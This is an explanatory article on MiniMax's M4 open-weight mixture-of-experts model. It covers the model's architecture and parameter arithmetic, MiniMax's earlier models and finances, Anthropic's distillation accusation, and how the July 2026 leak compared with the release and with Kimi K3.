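# MiniMax's 2.7-trillion-parameter open-weight model: the July 2026 reports and what followed

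## What is a 2.7-trillion-parameter open-weight model?

On 8 July 2026 the technology news site The Information, and then Reuters, reported that the Chinese company MiniMax was building a language model with 2.7 trillion parameters and might release it as early as the third quarter. MiniMax released the model as M4 on 3 December, with 2.74 trillion parameters. The company has promised to let anyone download the parameters, also called weights, but had not published them by 6 December.

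### Parameters, tokens and training

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every token that could come next. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, often a short word or part of a longer one. The word "glutamine", for example, may be split into pieces, one of which is "amine". MiniMax's earlier model M2 has a vocabulary of 200,064 tokens, according to the company's technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). To write a paragraph, the software picks one token from the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again.

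The parameters are the numbers inside the function, and they are set automatically during training. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, a program runs the model over a huge body of text, compares its prediction with the token that came next, and adjusts the parameters so that the right token becomes a little more probable. M2's pre-training used 29.2 trillion tokens of web pages, academic literature, books, program code and question-and-answer text, with extra weight on code, mathematics and science. Later stages adjust the same parameters to make the model useful for particular kinds of work.

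Once training ends, the parameters normally stay fixed, so whatever the model needs to know about a particular task has to be in the text it receives. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once. MiniMax extended M2's window in stages from about 8,000 tokens to 192,000, and says M4's is one million.

Long context windows matter most for agents. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools, without a person directing each step. Software around the model runs the commands it writes, adds the results to the context and calls the model again, sometimes hundreds of times. Every file, command and error message takes up more of the window. In *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026), the Chinese technology site ifanr describes a test of M4 before the launch. The testers asked for part of a ticketing website that would show buyers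 the view from any seat in a stadium. Two copies of M4 worked on it, one as adviser and one as builder. In an hour and a half, they produced more than 7,000 lines of code and a virtual stadium of nearly 50,000 seats. M4 also found and fixed a camera view blocked by the row in front.

### How a mixture of experts works

M4 is a stack of 68 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which draws in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward parts typically hold a large share of a model's parameters, as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains. A "dense" model uses all of these parameters for every token, so doubling its size roughly doubles the computation. A mixture of experts (MoE) avoids this by splitting each feed-forward part into many smaller blocks, called experts, and running only a few of them for each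 token.

The first four layers of M4 are dense. Each of the other 64 has 384 experts to choose from, plus one shared expert that always runs, according to Park (2026), in *MiniMax M4 출시*, a Korean summary of the model's technical report. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, set out the standard procedure for such a layer. With M4's numbers, a text token goes through it like this:

1. The token arrives as a list of 7,168 numbers, x, which represents the token in its context.
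2. A small learned component, the router, computes a score for each of the 384 experts from x.
3. The layer keeps the four experts with the highest scores and skips the other 380.
4. Each chosen expert Eᵢ processes x. The layer multiplies each result by a weight gᵢ, which it derives from the expert's score, and adds them up: y = Σ gᵢ · Eᵢ(x). The shared expert's output joins the sum.
5. The result passes to the next layer, which has its own router and its own experts.

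Training adjusts the router along with the rest of the model. Without correction, a router tends to send nearly all tokens to a handful of experts, while the rest learn little. In M2, MiniMax countered this partly by giving each expert an adjustable bias that raises or lowers that expert's score.

MiniMax also tested whether many small experts do better than a few large ones. It trained two small models on 500 billion tokens each, with the same total size and the same amount of computation per token. One picked 2 experts out of 32, and the other picked 8 out of 128. The second model scored higher on a mathematics test (24.1 against 19.6) and a programming test (32.5 against 29.7), but the two were almost level on general knowledge. MiniMax attributes the gains to the router having more combinations of experts to choose from. There are 496 ways to pick 2 experts from 32, and about 1.4 trillion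 ways to pick 8 from 128.

An MoE model therefore has two sizes. Its total parameters are all the parameters it has, and its active parameters are those it uses to process one token. M4 has 2.74 trillion of the first and 66 billion of the second, so about 2.4% of the model is at work on any one token. That is more than 4 in 384, or 1%, because attention, the dense layers and the shared experts run every time. A little algebra separates the two groups. Let A be the parameters that always run and R those in the selectable experts, and suppose that these experts are all the same size. Then, in billions:

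A + R = 2,740
A + (4/384) R = 66

The solution is R ≈ 2,702 and A ≈ 38. Nearly 99% of M4's parameters are in its 24,576 selectable experts, which have about 110 million parameters each.

### What the experts specialise in

Research on smaller MoE models does not support the idea that each "expert" specializes in a subject such as law or medicine. Reuters's July story described the design in roughly those terms, as "specialized subnetworks" that form "trillion-parameter databases" and give users deep knowledge of legal codes or rare software bugs.

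The French company Mistral AI checked whether the experts in its own model specialized by subject, and reported the result in *Mixtral of Experts* (2024). It counted how often the router chose each expert for different kinds of text. The pattern was very similar for scientific papers written in LaTeX (a typesetting language), biology abstracts and philosophy papers. It differed only for a set of mathematics problems, and only marginally.

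Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, had a language model describe hundreds of experts from the passages where each contributed most. They then checked whether a second language model could use the descriptions to recognise new passages of the same kind, and for most experts it could. Most of the experts had narrow jobs, such as completing chemical names after fragments like "amine" or closing brackets in LaTeX. A few were closer to the popular picture of experts as subject specialists, including one that worked mostly on patents and legal documents.

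Results from Lasy and colleagues suggest a messier pattern, in which each expert handles a mix of narrow, mostly unrelated features of the text. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and grouped those features by meaning. An expert in a single subject would have all 20 in one group, while a random assortment would cover between 16 and 17 groups. The average was about 11 in both models they reported. They suggest that this arrangement is efficient because features that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other.

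Both teams studied the same small model, OLMoE, so the choice of model does not explain their disagreement. It may come from their methods, because Herbst and colleagues described each expert from the moments when its effect was strongest, while Lasy and colleagues looked at whatever caused a token to be sent to that expert.

Some specialisation by subject appears at a finer scale, in the individual units inside experts, called neurons. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked neurons by how much they contributed to texts on medicine, mathematics, code and other subjects, then compared the top 6.25% for each. Two samples of text on the same subject shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples on different subjects shared 15–24%. The neurons for one subject lay in experts that also served other subjects, although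 routers favoured experts that held many of that subject's neurons. This explains why Mistral AI saw so little specialisation by subject when it counted experts.

None of these studies covers a model as large as M4. Herbst and colleagues left out the largest models because they lacked the computing power, though they expect their findings to hold for those too. If the findings hold for M4, nobody can reduce it to a smaller model for legal work by keeping only the "law experts", or remove its knowledge of biology by deleting a few others.

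### Why total size drives memory and active size drives computation

Whoever runs M4 has to store all of it. The space depends on the precision of each parameter, that is, how many bits the computer spends on the number. Eight bits make a byte, so the sums are short:

| Bits per parameter | Bytes per parameter | M4 (2.74 trillion) | M2 (230 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 5.5 TB | 460 GB |
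| 8 | 1 | 2.7 TB | 230 GB |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.4 TB | 115 GB |

Using fewer bits rounds the weights more coarsely, which can reduce quality, but developers often accept that. MiniMax's M2.5 and M2.7 use 8-bit weights, according to SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5 / M2.7*. The Chinese company DeepSeek stores V4-Pro's selectable experts at 4 bits and most of the rest at 8, according to the technical summary *DeepSeek V4*. With the same mix, M4 would take up about 1.4 TB, since almost all its parameters are in its selectable experts.

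It is hard to save memory by keeping idle experts on a disk, because the router makes a new selection in each of 64 layers for every token. At the speed ifanr saw, about 120 tokens a second, that makes nearly 7,700 rounds of selection a second for a single user. If the choices were random and even, 500 tokens would use more than 99% of the experts in a layer. Real choices are less scattered (Mistral AI found that neighbouring tokens often go to the same experts), but a busy service handles many users' texts at the same time. Operators therefore usually keep every expert in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast and scarce memory mounted beside an AI chip, as SemiAnalysis' *Active parameters* explains.

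The computation needed per token depends on the number of active parameters. Each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so aitower's *Inference vs Training Compute* gives a rule of thumb of 2 × N operations for N parameters. M4 has 66 billion active parameters and therefore needs about 132 billion operations per token. A dense model of the same total size would need about 5.5 trillion, some 42 times as many. M4 takes up 12 times the memory of M2, which has 9.8 billion active parameters, but needs less than 7 times the arithmetic.

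The sum leaves out the compute needed for attention over earlier tokens, which grows with context length. M4 limits this with sparse attention, in which each token attends only to selected earlier tokens. Long contexts also need additional memory for the KV cache, which stores intermediate results so the model doesn't have to recompute them.

The active parameter count also doesn't determine how fast a model runs or how much it costs to run. When the experts are spread over many chips, tokens have to travel to the right chip and back, and Raschka notes that this can take up a large part of the running time. The research group Epoch AI expects an MoE model to be cheaper to run than a dense model of the same total size, but more expensive than a dense model with the same active count. That would put M4's running cost between those of a 66-billion-parameter dense model and a 2.74-trillion-parameter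 one.

Developers do not always publish both the total and active parameter counts. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, announced Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion total parameters but gave no active count. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* estimates the active count at 50 billion, while the computing provider Akash Network puts it at 104 billion. The higher figure would mean about twice as much computation per token but the same memory requirement. Reuters's July story on MiniMax also gave only the total, 2.7 trillion, so readers could estimate the storage the model needs but not the computation.

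### Open-weight, open-source and API access

A model is open-weight if people can download its trained parameters and run it on their own machines. They can also train it further on their own data or study its internals as the researchers above did. They do not need the developer's permission for each use, and the developer cannot switch off their copies.

Open-source, in the stricter sense, requires more than open weights. It also includes the training data, the training code, and a licence that lets anyone use and change the result. Companies often blur the two terms. MiniMax announced that it would "release and open source" M2, yet its technical report describes the training data only in general terms. The difference affects what researchers can study. Zhou and colleagues also traced how neurons change during training, which they could not have done with finished weights alone, so they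 used what they call "fully open" models, with versions saved during training.

Open weights can still come with licence restrictions. According to the model directory labindex, commercial users of M3, the predecessor of M4, must credit MiniMax, and those with more than $20 million in yearly revenue need its written permission.

The third arrangement is access through an API (application programming interface). The developer keeps the weights on its own computers. Customers send text over the internet, get text back and usually pay by the token. The developer can refuse requests, change the model or withdraw it.

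For now M4 belongs in this last group. People can use it through MiniMax's API, its subscription plan and its coding tool, MiniMax Code. When Park described M4's public repository on 4 December, it contained a technical report and a notice that the weights were coming, but no weights or licence. MiniMax wants to complete safety evaluations before releasing the weights and hopes to do so within weeks, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026). Until the weights are out, nobody outside the company can check the figures for M4's design, including the 2.74 trillion and the 66 billion.

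## Who is MiniMax, and what had it built by July 2026?

MiniMax is a Shanghai company that first made its money from consumer apps and moved towards models for programming and agents during 2025. Its founder, Yan Junjie, used to be an executive at SenseTime, a Chinese computer-vision company, according to TMTPost's *China AI Firm MiniMax Jumps 50% in Hong Kong Trading Debut* (2026). Reuters dates the company's founding to 2021, Yicai Global's *MiniMax's Stock Doubles in Value* to December 2021, and the company's own profile, which Caproasia reproduces, to early 2022.

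MiniMax released its first text model in April 2022 and later added models for video, speech and music. Its main consumer products are Talkie, an app for chatting with AI characters, and the video generator Hailuo. By September 2025 MiniMax had more than 200 million users, as Caixin Global (2026) reported, but its revenue for the first nine months of that year was only $53.4 million, 73% of it from overseas. Its net loss for the same period was $512 million. In the first half of that year, $254 million of a $402 million loss was a non-cash charge from revaluing financial liabilities, as the Chinese business site Huxiu explains in *在座各位，谁还站MiniMax？* (2026).

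MiniMax listed in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026, the same week as its rival Zhipu. The offering raised about HK$4.8 billion, according to *MiniMax Group HK$4.8 billion IPO*, a notice from Davis Polk, the law firm that advised the company. That figure excludes the over-allotment option, which lets underwriters sell extra shares when demand is strong. TechNode (2026) reported HK$5.54 billion, about 15% more, which would fit full use of an option of the usual size. The shares doubled on the first day, and by March the company was worth about HK$430 billion. MiniMax planned to spend about 70% of the proceeds on developing large models over five years. In July, Reuters reported that it was also preparing a second listing on Shanghai's technology-focused STAR Market.

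### The language models before M3

MiniMax's language models first shrank and then grew again. The table gives parameters in billions and includes M4 for comparison.

| Model | Released | Total | Active | Share active | Context window (tokens) | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-01 | January 2025 | 456 | 45.9 | 10.1% | 1 million | Very long texts |
| M1 | June 2025 | 456 | 45.9 | 10.1% | 1 million | Long reasoning |
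| M2 | October 2025 | 230 | 9.8 | 4.3% | 192,000 | Coding and agents at low cost |
| M2.5 | February 2026 | 230 | 9.8 | 4.3% | 192,000 | Coding, search, office work |
| M2.7 | March 2026 | 230 | 9.8 | 4.3% | 200,000 | The same, plus work on its own development |
| M3 | June 2026 | 428 | 23 | 5.4% | 1 million | Long agent tasks, with image and video input |
| M4 | December 2026 | 2,740 | 66 | 2.4% | 1 million | Long agent tasks |

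MiniMax chose the size of the first of these models based on the hardware. The technical report *MiniMax-01* (2025) explains that the company wanted to process more than a million tokens on a single machine with eight AI chips and 640 GB of memory. At 8 bits per parameter, the model's 456 billion parameters take up 456 GB, which leaves 184 GB for the text and everything else.

To make M1, MiniMax trained the same network on another 7.5 trillion tokens of text, weighted towards science, code and reasoning. It then applied reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the RL stage took three weeks on 512 Nvidia H800 chips and cost $534,700 in chip rental, or about $2 per chip per hour. The sum covers only the RL stage, not the full cost of the model.

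M2 came out of MiniMax's own attempts to use agents for coding, user feedback and job applications. The company found the best closed models too slow and expensive and the open ones too weak, according to *Open-Weights Coding Leader*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. M2 has half as many total parameters as M1 and about a fifth as many active ones. MiniMax released it on 27 October 2025, during what Caixin Global (2025) called a "fierce price war", and charged $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens.

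M2 scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of tests that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis runs on every major model. This was a record for an open-weight model (Artificial Analysis, *MiniMax M2 Benchmarks and Analysis*, 2025), though OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 69. M2 used 120 million tokens to complete the tests, tied for the most of any model, which offset part of its price advantage.

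The record did not last long. When M2.5 came out on 12 February 2026, it scored 42 on a newer version of the index, against 50 for Zhipu's GLM-5 and 47 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax M2.5* (2026). (Artificial Analysis revises the index from time to time, and only scores from the same version are comparable.)

M2.7 followed on 18 March. MiniMax's researchers used it to read training logs, find faults and adjust settings in their own experiments, and estimate that it did 30% to 50% of this work. They also let it revise a programming tool over 100 rounds without help, which improved results on the company's internal tests by 30%. MiniMax did not release the weights until April, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI startup MiniMax open-sources self-evolving M2.7 model*. MiniMax also offered M3 and M4 to paying users before releasing their weights.

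### The case for few active parameters

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes the design with the slogan "mini activations can unleash maximum real-world intelligence". MiniMax argues that an agent has to finish each step before starting the next, so any computation saved per token makes the whole task faster as well as cheaper. On M2's download page, the company adds that developers can also run more attempts in parallel on the same budget. SemiAnalysis notes that MiniMax advertised M2.5 at launch as able to run continuously for an hour at 100 tokens a second for $1. The output alone, 360,000 tokens at $2.40 per million, would cost 86 cents.

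It is harder to tell whether having so few active parameters limits quality. The best evidence in MiniMax's favor is the progress from M2 to M2.5 and M2.7, which are all the same size. Between M2 and M2.7, scores rose by 11 to 34 points on all eleven benchmarks that MiniMax ran on the three models. The largest gain was on BrowseComp, which tests whether an agent can find obscure facts on the web. MiniMax attributes the improvement to better training tasks and better RL, so a model of this size evidently had plenty of room to improve.

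MiniMax also compared M2.7 with closed models from American companies, with mixed results. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests repairs to professional-grade code, M2.7 scored 56.2, close to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (57.3) and OpenAI's GPT 5.4 (57.7). It was well behind GPT 5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work (57.0 against 75.1), and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields (28.0 against 44.7). On MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, M2.7 came last with 81.8, down from M2.5's 85.2.

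MiniMax concludes that the series reached "parity" with systems that use about ten times as much computation per step. Its own scores support this claim for code repair, but much less for tasks that require broad knowledge. The factor of ten is also uncertain because the developers of the closed models do not publish parameter counts.

### Anthropic's accusation

Training on another company's model may be another reason such a small model did so well at coding. On 23 February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI of secretly training on Claude's outputs. In this technique, called distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains a weaker model to imitate them. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic's terms of service forbid competitors from doing it with Claude, and the company does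 not sell access to Claude in China.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) puts the total at more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges, about four-fifths, to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories get around the ban through resellers, which spread requests over large networks of accounts and replace each account that Anthropic closes.

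The requests Anthropic attributes to MiniMax focused on agentic coding and on using and coordinating tools. Anthropic says it identified the company from the requests' metadata and the infrastructure behind them, and matched the timing to MiniMax's public product plans. It also says it caught the campaign in progress. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, nearly half of the traffic switched to that model within 24 hours.

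Anthropic's post includes no response from MiniMax. Anthropic did not publish the logs or account records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. It also did not name the model that MiniMax was training. M2.5, released eleven days earlier, would fit the description, but an earlier release might too. The number of exchanges does not show how many were used in training or how much they improved the model.

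MiniMax had some use for Claude that did not involve training. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes running Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 through the company's coding benchmarks for comparison. A company doing that would also switch quickly to a new Claude model. But Anthropic says the volume and structure of the requests differed from normal use, and 13 million exchanges would be a lot for benchmarking.

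Anthropic also had its own interests, since it competes with MiniMax for programmers and used the findings in the same post to argue for American export controls on AI chips. Fortune (2026) reported the charge as an allegation and raised the question of where standard industry practice begins.

If the accusation is right, M2's results are weaker evidence for small models than they appear. The capabilities Anthropic lists are similar to those on which M2.7 came closest to Claude. This could be because MiniMax copied them, or because it simply trained hard for the tasks its customers pay for, as it says it did.

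### How M3 was received

MiniMax released M3 on 1 June 2026. According to MiniMax's model card, M3 has about 428 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active, more than twice M2's active count. M2 had returned to full attention for better quality, though it needs more compute. M3 uses sparse attention, which made a million-token window practical again. It can also process images and video and operate a desktop computer.

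In its launch announcement, MiniMax reported that M3 scored 59.0% on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 56.2% for M2.7. It also reported 66.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 74.2% on MCP Atlas, a test of coordinating many tools. SemiAnalysis collected other company figures, including 83.5 on BrowseComp and 75.2 on OSWorld-Verified, a test of using ordinary desktop software. MiniMax ran these tests itself.

Early independent results were also good. On 8 June Artificial Analysis scored M3 at 55 on its index, five points above M2.7 and one above the best open-weight models, Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro. M3 would lead the open-weight models once MiniMax published its weights, which the company expected to do within about ten days. On a test of realistic office and professional tasks, M3 matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 but remained behind Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Its factual knowledge was weak. It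 attempted only 31% of a set of difficult factual questions and answered 15% of the whole set correctly, though attempting so few also kept its rate of false answers low.

Then Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, released GLM-5.2. Huxiu writes that it overtook M3 after 12 days, and the dates roughly support this. Z.ai opened GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding plan on 13 June, 12 days after M3's launch, and published the weights on 16 June, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026). Artificial Analysis published an independent comparison, *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026), on the same day as the weights. GLM-5.2 scored 51 points on a revised index and M3 scored 44. M3's score had been 55, but it dropped because the index was revised.

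M3 kept some advantages over GLM-5.2, which accepts only text and used 43,000 output tokens per task, compared with M3's 24,000. An average task cost $0.46 with GLM-5.2 and $0.18 with M3. But DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched M3's 44 points at $0.05 a task, despite having more than twice as many active parameters. For customers, M3 was neither the best open-weight model nor the cheapest at its level. These costs depend on the prices companies charge, so they do not show what the models cost to run.

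A pricing dispute made matters worse. MiniMax had sold programmers a subscription called the Coding Plan, which limited how fast they could use the model but set no monthly limit on tokens. It replaced this with a Token Plan that charged by the number of tokens. Huxiu reports that the company did not consult users properly or move existing subscribers over smoothly, and that many of its core users were angry. The change hurt MiniMax because generous use at a low price had been its main attraction for programmers. The company soon announced a permanent 50% price cut and compensated users with extra tokens. Huxiu places the switch in March in one passage and after M3's launch in another, so its date is unclear.

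### Why a much larger model mattered

Programmers had become much more important to MiniMax by then. Business customers, most of them buying model access, brought in 30% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 63% a year later. According to Huxiu, the quality of a model's code largely determines whether such customers pay and how much. In March and May 2026, MiniMax's management said its next large model, M3 Pro, should match Claude Opus and put the company among the world's leading AI companies. The Information and Reuters described this model in July, five weeks after M3's launch. MiniMax had therefore planned M3 Pro before GLM-5.2 came out, but M3's brief lead made the new model's success more urgent.

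Huxiu blames M3's weakness on its size. M3 has 428 billion parameters, compared with 744 billion for GLM-5.2 and 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Huxiu calls this gap an order of magnitude and argues that it sets the limit on intelligence, but GLM-5.2 is only 1.7 times as large as M3, and V4-Pro 3.7 times. The test results also fit the argument poorly. V4-Pro only matched M3, and GLM-5.2 scored 11 points more than GLM-5.1 with the same number of total and active parameters, so added size doesn't explain Zhipu's lead over M3. MiniMax could catch up through better training as well as through a larger model.

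M4 has 6.4 times as many total parameters as M3 but only 2.9 times as many active ones, so it uses a smaller share of its parameters for each token. In that sense, MiniMax has taken the idea behind M2 further. But the argument for M2 was that it had notably few active parameters in absolute terms, and M4 has 66 billion, well above GLM-5.2's 40 billion and V4-Pro's 49 billion.

Users may not notice this as a loss of speed. M2 produced roughly 100 tokens a second through MiniMax's API, and ifanr's testers saw about 120 from M4. An operator can make up for a heavier model with more or faster chips, though this adds cost. The change is clearest for people who want to run the model themselves. When M2 was released, Willison pointed out that it fitted on a Mac Studio desktop with 256 GB of memory. M4 would need more than five times as much, even at 4 bits per parameter.

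## What did the July reports say, and did they hold up?

The reports of 8 July were right about the size of MiniMax's model, M4, but ranked it too high by size among open-weight models. MiniMax gave a figure of about 3 trillion parameters in August, and M4 has 2.74 trillion. Eight days after the reports, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a slightly larger open-weight model. The earliest release date the reports had mentioned was the end of the third quarter, and M4 arrived about nine weeks after that.

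### What each report claimed

The Information, citing two sources familiar with the project, reported that MiniMax was planning a model with 2.7 trillion parameters and intended to open-source it, possibly as early as the third quarter. It said the model was called M3 Pro internally, though the name could change before launch, and would be larger than any Chinese model then on the market. The Next Web's *MiniMax is building China’s biggest AI model yet* (2026) and The Decoder's *Chinese AI startup MiniMax plans to open-source a 2.7 trillion parameter model* give similar summaries of the article.

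Reuters' only source, a person with direct knowledge of the plan, gave the same size and earliest date. The person asked for anonymity because the information was not public. MiniMax declined to comment.

Reuters credited The Information with reporting the details first. Reuters' own source may have been one of the two people who had spoken to The Information, so the story rested on two or three people. If the same person spoke to both, the agreement between the reports adds little evidence.

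| Claim | The Information | Reuters | Outcome by 6 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 2.7 trillion parameters | 2.7 trillion parameters | 2.74 trillion |
| Name | M3 Pro, may change | None given | M4 |
| Open release | Planned | Calls the model open-weight | Promised, but no weights yet |
| Date | As early as the third quarter | As early as the third quarter | 3 December |
| Rank | Largest Chinese model on the market | Largest open-weight model from a Chinese company, possibly in the world | Slightly smaller than Kimi K3 |

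The claim about rank could have come from the source or from the reporter, because Reuters puts it in the same sentence as the size, right after the words "told Reuters". The reporter seems more likely, because the article goes on to name the models that MiniMax's would overtake, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and LongCat-2.0, from the Chinese delivery company Meituan. Each has 1.6 trillion parameters. Someone who knew MiniMax's plans could vouch for the size of its model, but not for what competitors would release in the meantime.

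Much of the rest of the reporting was background. Both summaries of The Information's article say that larger models tend to be better at complex reasoning and multi-step tasks, without naming anyone who holds that view. Reuters reported that unnamed analysts consider a trillion parameters a critical threshold for agents.

The Decoder also mentioned recent reports that the Chinese government wanted tighter controls on future open releases. The Next Web wrote that Beijing was considering limiting who abroad could use China's best models. Such controls could have kept MiniMax from publishing its weights. Moonshot still published K3's weights later that month, and MiniMax still promises to publish M4's.

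Reuters's source also predicted that MiniMax would launch a video-generation model called H3 later in July. MiniMax did release H3, and its downloads had passed 200 million by early December, according to Securities Times' *直击MiniMax伙伴日* (2026). The release suggests that the source knew the company's plans well.

### What happened to MiniMax's shares

MiniMax's shares rose in Hong Kong on 8 July, but the news of its planned model may explain little of the rise. Newsquawk's *China’s MiniMax reportedly plans to launch a 2.7tln Parameter Model* (2026), a headline from a news service for traders, is marked 08:15 and "EU session" but gives no time zone. If that is London time, the headline appeared at 15:15 in Hong Kong, 45 minutes before the market closed. If it is Central European time, the headline appeared at 14:15, and if it is Greenwich Mean Time, the market had already closed. Unless traders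 had already heard the story elsewhere, most of the day's trading took place before they could react to it.

The gain did not last. On 9 July, a six-month lock-up expired, allowing MiniMax's early investors to sell their shares for the first time since the January listing. *MiniMax Sinks for Second Day* (Liu, 2026) reports that the shares fell 18% that day to HK$297.40, even though several large investors had publicly promised to keep theirs. That fall implies a closing price of about HK$363 on the day of the reports.

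On 10 July MiniMax announced it would raise about HK$16 billion by selling new shares and convertible bonds, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. Its share price fell another 9.8% to HK$268.60, bringing the two-day loss to about 26%. A lock-up expired and the company announced a large share sale in the same week, so the fall shows very little about what investors thought of the planned model.

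There is no evidence that MiniMax arranged the leak, though news of a very large model was useful to a company about to ask investors for money. Neither report says why its sources spoke. The fundraising made the plan more believable, because MiniMax said it would spend 80% of the net proceeds on AI infrastructure and model development, and a model six times the size of M3 would need a great deal of both.

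The finished model had a much clearer effect. On 4 December, the day after M4's launch, the shares rose by as much as 48%, according to 财新网's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026).

### How MiniMax confirmed the size

MiniMax confirmed the plan on 26 August, seven weeks after the reports, including the internal name and approximate size that anonymous sources had given. In a conference call on its half-year results, it said it was developing two models, M3.1 and M3 Pro, and expected M3 Pro to have about 3 trillion parameters. It would also expand reinforcement learning and training on long tasks, according to 每日经济新闻's *MiniMax：未来MiniMax M3 Pro的参数规模预计提升至约3T* (2026).

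The August figure of "about 3 trillion" is compatible with the 2.7 trillion reported in July, because people in the industry round freely at this scale. Moonshot describes K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, as a "3T-class" model, and ifanr gives M4's size as 3 trillion. The August figure therefore doesn't show that MiniMax had enlarged the model since July, but it is too rough to confirm exactly 2.7 trillion.

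MiniMax gives the total as 2.74 trillion parameters in its M4 launch announcement, which rounds to the 2.7 trillion in the July reports. The leaked figure was still accurate five months later because developers normally settle a model's size before pre-training begins. The number of layers, the number of experts and the size of each expert determine how many parameters a model has, and changing them later usually means repeating much of the work. By July, anyone who had seen the design could have known the size almost exactly, while the release date still depended on how the training went.

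### Are M3 Pro and M4 the same model?

M3 Pro and M4 are very probably the same model, although MiniMax does not appear to have said so outright. The best evidence is the size. MiniMax described M3 Pro as having about 3 trillion parameters, then released M4 with 2.74 trillion. Its website now lists M4, M3.1 Flash and M3 as its language models, but no M3 Pro, so the two models from the August call seem to have been released as M3.1 Flash and M4. The Information's sources had also warned that the name could change.

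The dates also fit, since M4 was already in development when the anonymous sources described a model of the same size in July. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, said at a company event for partners on 6 December that work on M4's design had begun a year earlier, which would be around December 2025, as Ifeng's *闫俊杰复盘MiniMax一年* (2026) reports. According to Securities Times, M4 finished pre-training about two months before the event, so around early October.

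If M3 Pro were a different model from M4, MiniMax would have had to develop two models of nearly 3 trillion parameters at about the same time and then drop one without saying so. This is unlikely for a company that describes its lack of computing power as a persistent constraint. MiniMax also trained M4 the way it had said it would train M3 Pro, with heavy reinforcement learning, which used the equivalent of 20% of the pre-training compute.

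The finished model may still differ from the one the sources knew in July. Yan said that MiniMax had rebuilt about 80% of its infrastructure over the past year. After M3's disappointing reception, it also reorganised so that the whole company, rather than one department, worked on language models. Parts of the training could have changed or been restarted. The evidence supports a single project with a stable size, but does not show that every part of M4's design was in place by July.

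### How Kimi K3 took first place

On 8 July, a model with 2.7 trillion parameters would have been the largest from China, about 1.7 times the size of V4-Pro or LongCat-2.0. On 16 July, Moonshot announced K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026) reported the company's claim that K3 was the largest open-weight system in the world. Nine days earlier, Reuters had suggested that MiniMax's model would hold that position.

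Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, the deadline it had promised and eleven days after it announced the model. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) describes the licence as a modified version of the permissive MIT licence. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* quotes the model's download page, which names a separate "Kimi K3 License", and concludes that it is not the MIT licence. The download page is the better evidence because it sets out the terms users accept.

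The download page also confirms that K3 has 104 billion active parameters, as Akash Network had written. Moonshot's announcement did not specify the number.

| | Kimi K3 | MiniMax M4 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 2.8 trillion | 2.74 trillion |
| Active parameters | 104 billion | 66 billion |
| Share active | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| Selectable experts used per token, in each expert layer | 16 of 896 | 4 of 384 |
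| Shared experts, in each expert layer | 2 | 1 |
| Context window (tokens) | 1,048,576 | 1 million |
| Weights | Published 27 July | Promised |

The gap in total size is even smaller than the table suggests. SemiAnalysis lists the settings in K3's configuration file, and these allow a closer estimate than 2.8 trillion. K3 has 93 layers, and 92 of them contain experts. An expert of this type normally consists of three grids of numbers, which in K3 measure 3,584 by 3,072 each. This gives:

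Parameters per expert: 3 × 3,584 × 3,072 ≈ 33 million
All selectable experts: 92 × 896 × 33 million ≈ 2.72 trillion
Experts used for one token: 92 × 16 × 33 million ≈ 49 billion

About 55 billion of the 104 billion active parameters therefore run for every token. Adding the selectable experts brings the total to about 2.78 trillion, so K3 is only about 1.4% larger than M4.

The two models differ more in how they use their parameters. M4's experts have about 110 million parameters each, more than three times as many as K3's, but M4 selects only 4 per layer. For each token, M4 uses about 28 billion parameters in the selected experts and 38 billion that always run. The corresponding figures for K3 are 49 billion and 55 billion, so K3 needs about 58% more computation per token, before counting attention over earlier tokens. In a small experiment by MiniMax, many small experts did better than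 a few large ones at the same total size, and K3 goes further toward many small experts than M4 does.

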